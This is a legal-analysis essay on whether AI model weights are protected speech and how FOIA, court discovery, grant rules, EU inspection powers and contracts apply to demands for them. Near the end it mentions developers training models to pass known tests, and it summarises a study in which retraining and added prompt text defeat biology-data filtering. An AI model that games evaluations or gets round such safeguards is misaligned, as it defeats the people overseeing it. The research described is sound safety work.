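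Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same kind of rule because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Junger did not have to prove how programmers used his program. The judges said that what the code could do mattered at a later step, when a court applied intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back for that step without deciding whether the export rules would pass.

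*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a government can win even when a court accepts that code is speech. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and federal law prohibited distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that a program's communication with an ordinary user sometimes is. It treated code that one programmer sends to another as speech, even if it is object code, because a skilled reader can learn something from it. But the court found that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which was not speech. It held that the law passed intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program.

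### The first Defense Distributed case

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down, arguing that putting them online exported weapons data to foreigners without a licence. The company complied but sued in 2015 and asked for an order letting it publish while the case went on.

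In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the trial judge's refusal. Two of its three judges reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would harm the company temporarily, while wrongly allowing publication would leave the files online forever. Judge Warren made much the same comparison in the *Progressive* case. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented and would have treated the licensing rule as a prior restraint.

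Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In the summer of 2018, the government settled, although it had won at every stage. It agreed to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued to stop the release, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it on July 31, but the company had already put the files back online for a few days. After five years of dispute, no court had ruled on whether the files were speech, and anyone who wanted a copy could find one.

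### The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed. That November the state made it a crime to give certain digital files to people in New Jersey who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The ban covers files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed sued, along with the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted the files.

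On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected the company's argument that all computer code is protected speech. Krause, writing for all three judges, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone challenging a law must show that the particular use of code it restricts communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

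Krause thought the comparison with musical scores failed because a score has no purely functional use, while a program can make something happen without communicating anything to a person. She also argued that an act is not speech just because people can learn from it, borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank. If all code were speech, she added, even laws against distributing ransomware would be suspect.

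The company also argued that its files were information and that the Supreme Court had said spreading information is speech. Krause responded by citing earlier cases on navigation charts. Charts convey information, but courts have treated them as technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book, because users simply rely on them.

Under her test, judges look at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
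- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating with whom, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not contain enough facts to apply this test. The complaint listed file formats without explaining what each file contained, how people used it or which files were ready to print. Some of the files were plain text about federal gun laws, and New Jersey had not banned those files. The company asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and Krause rejected this as a bare conclusion. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add details, but it kept the complaint as written, and the appeals court made the dismissal final.

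The ruling therefore did not decide whether a gun design is speech. Krause acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code. It was reasonable to expect the company to describe its own files, especially after the trial judge had told it what was missing. A drawback of the rule is that the case ended at the complaint, so New Jersey never had to produce evidence that the files were dangerous or that its law would keep them from criminals.

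### The petition to the Supreme Court

The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considered function too early. They point out that courts accept that a threat is speech, even though it frightens people, and then ask when the government may punish it. They want code to get the same treatment, as it did in *Junger*. They also complain that a challenger with an unfamiliar technology may need to include an expert's explanation in its first filing.

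That last objection is fair, but the comparison with threats is less convincing. A threat works only if someone understands it, whereas a printer can follow a file that no human has read. The lawyers reply that the files cannot make a gun without more software, equipment and human judgment. If the company's complaint had explained this in enough detail, the case might have gone further.

The appeals courts do disagree. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five-part test and denied a challenger temporary relief because its complaint also lacked the necessary facts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, has had no binding decision on the subject since it withdrew *Bernstein*.

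Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10, 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, No. 26-184. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24, which usually means that at least one justice wants to look more closely. The state filed its opposition on November 25. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case.

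The justices might take the case without deciding whether code is protected speech. The petition also asks whether the case should have gone back to Texas, where it began, because the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that a Texas judge was wrong to transfer it to New Jersey. If the justices agreed with the Fifth Circuit, they could send the case back to Texas on that ground alone.

### The argument over weights

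Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, starts from the premise that code is speech only when people use it roughly as they use language or mathematical notation. Engineers read one another's source code to understand ideas, but weights, he writes, "serve primarily as instructions to order machines to act".

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that this confuses the program, which contains the instructions, with the weights, which are data the program works on. Paradis describes the software more accurately, but the distinction may not matter much in court, because a design for a gun part is also data, and the Third Circuit's test depends on what people do with a file. Rozenshtein anticipates a version of Paradis's argument that compares weights to scientific data, such as the output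 of a seismograph. He answers that people use seismograph readings to describe the world, whereas they mainly use weights to get a computer to do something.

Rozenshtein next argues that nobody can read weights. A programmer can quickly follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert cannot tell what a list of its weights means. Paradis answers that raw electronic data is nearly always unreadable. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits on a CD, yet the song is speech. Instrumental music is also speech, even though it has no literal meaning.

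One weakness of the comparison is that a CD player reproduces a recording somebody made, while a model answers whatever its user asks, usually with new text. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their source material far more than a CD does, but sees no reason in existing law why this should matter. Rozenshtein's premise is weak for a different reason, because it depends on the current state of research. Scientists already exchange weights to test claims about how models work inside, somewhat as Bernstein's colleagues used source code, and the resemblance will grow if scientists get better at interpreting weights.

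The third dispute is over authorship. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that no human writes weights, because an automated process produces them. They add that developers do not design a general model to express anything in particular. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of a beetle that its engineers know nothing about.

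Paradis replies that people decide what the process learns from. Someone who trained a model only on Fox News transcripts would get very different answers from someone who used MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expression, even when a company uses algorithms to curate it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the same case to argue that the First Amendment protects a company's choices of training data, alignment goals and guardrails. (Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested that a company's claim might weaken if it left such choices to an AI tool.)

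This is Paradis's best argument, and it would be strong against a law that told developers which opinions their models should express. He points out that Chinese regulators already do this by inspecting training data. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. The argument is weaker against a rule on models that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer's choice of news sources does not affect that ability.

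Paradis concludes that language models are "no less deserving of First Amendment protection than the sum of their parts", and that laws on their size, development or distribution should face strict scrutiny. He limits this claim to models trained on language and would treat one trained on protein structures like any other scientific data. His argument that a model deserves the same protection as its parts seems weak for mechanical uses of a model, since a model made from speech can do things that speech cannot.

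Rozenshtein allows two exceptions to his view. First, the First Amendment would apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. Second, restricting weights might stop people from using a model to express themselves or to learn. He thought this would seldom matter because most people use models over the internet. The second exception looks more important since the June 2026 export order, which interrupted such access.

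### Algorithms, weights, outputs and papers

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They expect judges to protect a company's algorithms less than a university's. They expect no protection for weights, which they compare to object code.

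*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) overstates *Bernstein* when it compares model weights to object code. It says the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the judges left that question open, and *Corley* later accepted that object code can be speech between programmers. Rozenshtein's point that people don't read weights better supports the paper's conclusion against protecting them. The paper presents its analysis as a starting point for future work.

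| Item | Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein | Paradis | Mark and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Speech when people use them to communicate | Mostly instructions, so intermediate scrutiny | Probably speech |
| Weights | Almost never speech | Speech, so strict scrutiny | Probably not speech |
| A model's answers | Generally not a human's speech, though listeners have some rights | Unsettled | Probably the user's speech, made with a tool |

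Paradis thus ranks weights and algorithms in the opposite order from Mark and Scher. The disagreement over answers also matters, because a government could restrict a model for the answers it gives. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, so a chatbot's answers are protected even if no human wrote them. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive foreign propaganda, which gives this argument some support. Mark and Scher doubt that having a listener is enough to make a sound or a text speech, and they base protection on the user's intention instead.

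Even if weights are partly speech, a judge would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what a model can do. A law limited to models that could help cause mass deaths would have a good chance of surviving that scrutiny. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that the Supreme Court allows restrictions on some very dangerous speech, including speech that is part of a crime. They also describe laws that should fail, such as one that sets safety standards too high for any developer to meet.

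### What a licensing scheme needs

A government that wanted to review models before release would probably set up a licensing scheme. The leading case on licences for speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it, but prosecuted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because cinema owners might wait months for a judge to review a rejection.

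*Freedman* and related cases require four safeguards:

- **Clear standards.** The law must tell officials when to refuse, so that they cannot simply block what they dislike.
- **A quick decision.** Officials must approve or refuse within a short, fixed time.
- **Court review.** A judge must be able to settle the matter promptly.
- **The burden on the government.** The censor has to justify the refusal, and the speaker does not have to justify speaking.

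The withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* found that the encryption rules failed this test. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would conflict with national security, a referral to the president had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The export powers behind the June 2026 order have some of the same defects.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech and proposes that any licensing scheme for them include First Amendment safeguards regardless. This is sensible because the safeguards would protect developers from delay and favouritism even if the Supreme Court later decides that weights are not speech. If the Court decides that they are, a scheme with these safeguards might survive, which would let officials keep their power over dangerous models.

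However, the safeguards would change how AI licensing works. Mark and Scher draw on aviation and medicine, where a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. Legislators could combine the two by requiring the developer to hand over the model and its test results, then giving officials a fixed period to approve the release or persuade a judge to stop it. A short deadline might be hard to meet if the tests take weeks. Officials might also need to show the judge secret evidence about weapons, which would require a closed hearing.

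A licensing rule for model weights might not need every *Freedman* safeguard. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city could issue permits for large events in parks without following all of *Freedman*'s procedures, because the permit rules did not depend on what people said there. The city still needed clear standards and effective court review. A government lawyer would argue that a rule based on a model's dangerous abilities is likewise unrelated to the content of speech. A developer would answer that a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon cannot easily be separated from the content of its output.

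### A research paper with weights attached

Suppose a university team trains a model that can design more dangerous viruses. The team wants to publish a paper about the discovery, along with the training code and the weights, but the government orders it not to publish anything.

The paper is the easiest part to defend as protected speech. Rozenshtein agrees with Mark and Scher that academic research is speech, so the government would have to meet the strict test for prior restraints to block publication. The training code would probably get some protection under every test since *Bernstein*, provided the team explained how other researchers would read and use it.

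On Rozenshtein's view, attaching the weights to a paper would not make them speech. The team could make a stronger case under the Third Circuit's test by showing that readers need the weights to check the paper's claims. That would be a communicative purpose, although anyone could also use the weights to design a virus. The government could then argue, as in *Corley*, that it was restricting only what the weights do. It might also offer to let approved scientists examine them in a secure laboratory, which would strengthen its claim that the restriction went no further than necessary.

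Paradis would apply strict scrutiny if the model had learned mainly from language, but might accept less protection if it had learned only from genetic sequences. This is odd, because the second model could be more dangerous. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the order was narrow enough. An order that covered the weights but allowed the paper would be much easier to defend than one that covered both.

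Publishing the paper and the code but withholding the weights makes sense for the largest models, because a reader would still have to pay for a very expensive training run. Withholding the weights would achieve much less for a small biological model that another laboratory could train in a week. Most of the danger would then come from publishing the paper and the code, which the First Amendment protects most clearly.

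## What happens when someone demands model weights

The First Amendment can help a developer that wants to publish its weights, but most leading AI companies want to keep theirs secret. Few courts or agencies have had to decide whether someone else can demand a copy. A hypothetical example shows how existing rules would probably apply.

Suppose an American company called Tarn has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computers. It sells access through an API in the United States and Europe but guards the weights closely. A grant from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for part of the training. A university supplied data in return for a written promise that Tarn would publish the weights within two years. A federal testing office also has a copy of the weights, under an agreement that lets it use them only for security tests.

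### A journalist's FOIA request

A journalist asks the testing office for its copy of the model weights. FOIA covers only "agency records", meaning material that the agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. FOIA therefore does not cover Tarn's own copy, even though federal money helped pay for it. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that a grantee's files do not become agency records just because the agency could have asked for them.

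It is harder to say whether the testing office would have to release its copy. The nearest precedent began in 1993, when John Gilmore, the programmer who had posted Ralph Merkle's encryption paper, asked the Energy Department for CLERVER, a video-conferencing program that a contractor had written while running one of the department's laboratories. Gilmore planned to put it on the internet. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy*, Judge William Orrick (1998) ruled that CLERVER was not an agency record, because the department had only a licence to use it for government purposes and so did not control it. He also thought the program revealed nothing about how the department worked. Exemption 4 would have protected CLERVER even if it had been an agency record, because nobody would pay the contractor for a program that was free online. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update* (1998) called this the first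 case to expressly recognise that kind of commercial harm from releasing copyrighted software.

The testing office has even fewer rights over Tarn's weights than the Energy Department had over CLERVER, so it would probably win on the same reasoning. A federal appeals court took a similar view of control in 2024, when it held that a Senate committee's report on CIA detention was not an agency record although several agencies had copies, according to Mulvey and Holzerland in *Updates from the Courts*. Congress has a special claim to control its own papers, but possession alone was evidently not enough to make the report an agency record.

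The journalist would have some good replies. Orrick acknowledged that judges, not Congress, had invented the requirement that a record reveal something about the agency, and in *Milner* the Supreme Court refused to let judges rewrite another part of FOIA. Orrick also relied on the contractor's copyright, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may have no copyright protection, because an automated process rather than a person sets their values. Tarn's agreement with the testing office would still restrict what the office could do with its copy.

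The answer might change if an agency used the model in its own work. Orrick distinguished two cases in which judges had treated software as an agency record. One program was needed to understand the data in a government study, and an agency had used the other to decide how to perform audits. The Department of Energy's *Case No. VFA-0254* contrasts generic software with a program "uniquely tailored" to a database. If a tax agency trained a model on its own files to choose whom to audit, that model would look much more like an agency record than Tarn's. The testing office examines Tarn's model but does not rely on it to make decisions, though the journalist could argue that nobody can check the test results without it.

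Exemption 4 would probably protect the weights from disclosure anyway, because Tarn keeps them private. In that case nobody would have to decide how dangerous the model was. The journalist would get the agreement with Tarn, some correspondence and any parts of the test reports that no exemption covered.

The office would probably not have to put the journalist's questions to the model either. In January 2025 a federal judge held that a Defense Department agency did not have to write a program to produce a list that did not exist, according to the American Society of Access Professionals' *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026). The requester appealed. A model's answer to a question nobody has asked seems at least as clearly a new record as that list.

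### Discovery in a copyright suit

Novelists sue Tarn for training on their books. They ask for the weights, arguing that the model has memorised passages and that the file therefore contains copies. Civil discovery covers electronic files of every kind, so the duty to disclose applies to weights if they are relevant and the request is proportionate.

Few rulings mention model weights. A federal court in California issued one on June 15, 2026, in a suit by Disney and other plaintiffs against Midjourney, an image-generation company. Midjourney had sought information about the plaintiffs' own use of AI. The court ordered them to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they had trained AI to make consumer images or videos of the disputed works, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights", as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can't force Disney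 to disclose the prompts it used*. A party under such an order can usually choose a few documents that establish the facts, so a studio could probably describe its weights without handing over a copy.

Judges may expect a party demanding model weights to try something less sensitive first. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which are suing Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have added xAI's chatbot as well. In January 2026, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request in *X Corp. v. Apple Inc.* He found the code irrelevant, and added that a party seeking such material would have to show it had first tried to get the information another way. OpenAI had already produced technical descriptions of the relevant interfaces, and had offered to agree that neither side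 would use proprietary code as evidence.

The novelists have a stronger argument for relevance than Musk's companies did, because they say the model itself copies their work. They also do not need to prove this in advance. In a suit by authors against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required the plaintiffs to show only that the discovery they wanted was "a worthwhile endeavor". Debevoise reports that the court let them have Meta's fine-tuning datasets but did not make Meta produce the raw data, because there was so much of it.

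Tarn would argue that the request was disproportionate and that the weights were a trade secret. The magistrate judge would probably give the novelists access to training data, a sample of users' conversations and some way of questioning the model. In a music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts with Claude's answers, according to Midpage's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. The publishers had wanted a larger sample, and Anthropic had called five million too many.

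If the judge did order access to the weights, the usual secure room would need some changes. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* explains that lawyers have already adapted source code inspection rules for use with training data, and predicts more changes because of the amount of data involved. An expert can read source code on a screen and take notes, but can learn almost nothing by looking at a list of weights, so the room would need enough computing power to run the model, and the expert would need to bring in analysis software.

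### An expert who needs an export licence

Suppose the novelists' best expert is a Canadian computer scientist who works in Boston on a temporary visa. If the weights are controlled technology, showing them to her is a deemed export to Canada. The Commerce Department has had no control category for weights since it rescinded the 2025 rule, so she would probably not need a licence. But if Tarn had received an is-informed letter like Anthropic's, she would need one even to ask the model a question.

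A protective order cannot replace that licence, because the export regulations have no general exception for court-ordered disclosure and the judge in a copyright case cannot issue a licence. A model protective order for patent cases in northern California has an optional clause that makes disclosure subject to export law and requires the party producing the material to identify anything controlled. This is sensible because Tarn would be the exporter and would know more about its own file, but it also gives Tarn a chance to delay an expert it does not want to face.

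The novelists could wait for a licence, or ask an American colleague to run the tests and pass on only results that were not controlled. They could also find another expert, but other rules already limit the choice. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a suit by artists against AI image companies, a judge upheld an order barring an academic expert, Dr. Zhao, from seeing the companies' most confidential information. The court treated him as a competitor because he had released tools designed to disrupt their products. He could still testify, but only without that information. A few such exclusions could leave the novelists with no expert who was both qualified and eligible.

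### The funder's data-sharing condition

The National Science Foundation asks Tarn to share what the grant produced. Whether this includes the weights depends on the funder's definitions. Federal grant rules define research data as recorded factual material that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate research findings. The National Institutes of Health uses a similar definition in its sharing policy.

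Weights do not look much like factual material, because a training process calculates them from data rather than recording something about the world. But both definitions also refer to what other scientists need. If Tarn published a paper claiming that its model had found a new way to search for software flaws, another laboratory could hardly confirm this without the model. The National Science Foundation has also long expected grantees to share "other supporting materials" from their work, a phrase that is broader than "data" and could plausibly cover weights.

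Tarn's best answer depends on which rule the officials use. If they use the general definition of research data, Tarn could answer that it excludes trade secrets and commercial information, and that private money paid for most of the training. Under a sharing plan like those NIH requires, Tarn could propose limits because the model is dangerous. Here a developer can argue openly about hazard to officials who know the science, which it cannot easily do under FOIA. The officials could accept the training code, the test results and supervised access for other researchers instead of the weights. If they insisted on the weights, Tarn would have to decide whether keeping them secret was worth risking future grants.

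### The European Union's request to inspect

The European Commission has a much more direct power. Its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate large-scale dangers, which the AI Act calls systemic risks, or to check that the developer is complying with the Act if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give reasons and a deadline, and state the possible fines for refusing.

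*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out the rules for carrying out Article 92. It lists "access to model weights" among the kinds of access that officials may request, although Article 92 does not mention weights. Officials can also ask to inspect and change the state of a running model, and can demand all the access that the developer's own employees have. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so Tarn could argue that officials who want to measure its model's hacking ability need only a version without filters, not the weights.

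The model's danger would not excuse a refusal, and would probably be the reason for the request. The rules address the hazard by controlling who sees the material. Outside experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security measures. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess those measures and consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the past year. Tarn may raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications, but the Commission decides. A developer that objected to the whole request could take the Commission to the EU's courts.

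The Commission may require a developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning which tests officials run and training the model to pass them, but it also removes a record that might help the developer detect copying of the weights.

American export law could make the request impossible to satisfy. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a licence for access by any foreign person, which would have included officials in Brussels and their experts. If Tarn received a similar letter, it might face a European fine for refusing access or an American penalty for granting it. The implementing regulation contains no exception for this situation. The two governments would probably negotiate, but Tarn would be in a very uncomfortable legal position in the meantime.

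### The promise to publish

Of the five duties, only the contract with the university plainly requires Tarn to publish the weights. Two years have passed, and the model has turned out to be far better at hacking than either side expected. Tarn refuses to publish, and the university sues.

A government order forbidding release would be Tarn's best defence, but an export licence requirement may not be enough. The university could argue that the exclusion for published material lets Tarn post the weights without a licence. Tarn would then have to persuade the judge that the law was at least unclear enough to excuse a delay.

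Without an order, Tarn would have to rely on public policy, which judges distrust as an excuse for breaking a promise. Tarn might still persuade the judge to award money instead of ordering publication, because publication could harm strangers and nobody could undo it. The university might accept hosted access for its own researchers as part of a settlement, but that would give nothing to other people who had expected to download the model.

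A licence that forbids cyberattacks, which the two sides might also consider, would do little to reduce the danger of publishing the weights. Criminals would ignore the licence, and if *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* is right about copyright, Tarn might not be able to enforce it even against a law-abiding company that got the weights from someone else.

| Demand | Does the duty reach the weights? | Best ground for withholding | Who decides? | What does the requester probably get? |
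|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request to the testing office | Probably not, because the office does not control its copy | Not an agency record, or Exemption 4 | The office, then a federal judge | The agreement and parts of the test reports |
| Discovery in the copyright suit | Yes, if relevant and proportionate | Proportionality and trade secrecy | A magistrate judge, then a district judge | Training data, sampled conversations and supervised queries |
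| The funder's sharing condition | Unclear, and it depends on the funder's definition | Trade secrecy, or limits in the sharing plan | The funding agency | Code, test results and perhaps hosted access |
| The EU's request to inspect | Yes, expressly | None based on hazard, though Tarn can argue that less access is enough | The European Commission, then the EU's courts | Whatever access the evaluation needs, in confidence |
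| The contract to publish | Yes | A government order, or public policy | A judge | Money, hosted access or publication |

### Questions instead of a copy

Nobody can redact part of a weights file, so a requester who gets the file gets all of the model's abilities, including any unrelated to the case.

A developer that lets people question its model can restrict what the model shows them, somewhat like redacting a document. The novelists need to know whether the model repeats their books and do not need its help with hacking, so Tarn can leave its cybersecurity filter on while their expert works. Tarn can turn the filter off for European officials who want to measure the model's hacking ability. Neither group needs to take a copy of the weights.

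Whoever runs the computer can make this arrangement unfair. When *The New York Times* wanted to inspect OpenAI's models, OpenAI capped the newspaper's queries and proposed to charge retail prices for more, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), a summary of an Ars Technica report. A plaintiff may need thousands of attempts to find out how often a model repeats a text, so a cap can limit what the plaintiff can prove.

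Questions can also reveal a lawyer's strategy. In the Midjourney case, the court let the plaintiffs withhold the prompts they had tried but left out of their complaint, because these reflected their lawyers' thinking. But as Tushnet notes, Midjourney is still free to search its own records for the same prompts. The Commission's power to switch off logging solves this problem for European officials. A judge could give a litigant similar protection by ordering Tarn to provide a fixed version of the model on a machine whose logs Tarn could not read. A neutral specialist might keep the logs in case somebody misused the access.

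Some questions still require the weights. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses xAI's allegation that an employee named Li took its source code. Without deep access to a rival's weights, training data and development history, it may be impossible to establish whether a particular piece of stolen code contributed to the rival model's abilities. Two models can give similar answers for innocent reasons. In such a dispute, an expert could examine the weights on the developer's premises. This would be intrusive, but no copy would have to leave the building.

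### Can filtering the training data work like redaction?

A developer might instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

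The team first had another AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter threw out any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power for training.

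The researchers then tested the models on facts related to biological weapons that are not instructions for making them. One sample question was which mutations appeared consistently when H5N1 flu spread through the air between mammals, the subject of Ron Fouchier's disputed paper. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

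Filtering also held up well when the researchers tried to reverse it. They trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. This matters for open weights because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. But the attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a determined group could try much harder.

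The filtered models could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a summary of a relevant scientific paper with each question, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Other safeguards helped with this, but none worked when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere. Redacting a document has the same limit, since blacking out a fact achieves little if the reader can look it up.

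Companies that keep their weights private could use this weakness to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a developer could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of the missing material only for trusted users. An approved virologist would get full answers, while everyone else would get answers from the filtered model alone.

The experiments covered only biology, though O'Brien and colleagues write that developers could apply the method to other subjects. Hacking knowledge would probably be harder to filter out. A capable model might work out many attacks from a general understanding of software, whereas it could not easily work out which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Removing enough material to prevent this would probably make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

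Filtering would also come too late for most of the demands on Tarn. The company cannot filter the training data of a model it has already trained. It would have to train a new one at great expense, and a court or agency that asked for the existing weights would get a different file. The university might accept a filtered model in a settlement, but that model might still be good at hacking. Filtering suits a funder or contract partner better at the start of a project, when both sides can still agree on what to leave out of the training data.
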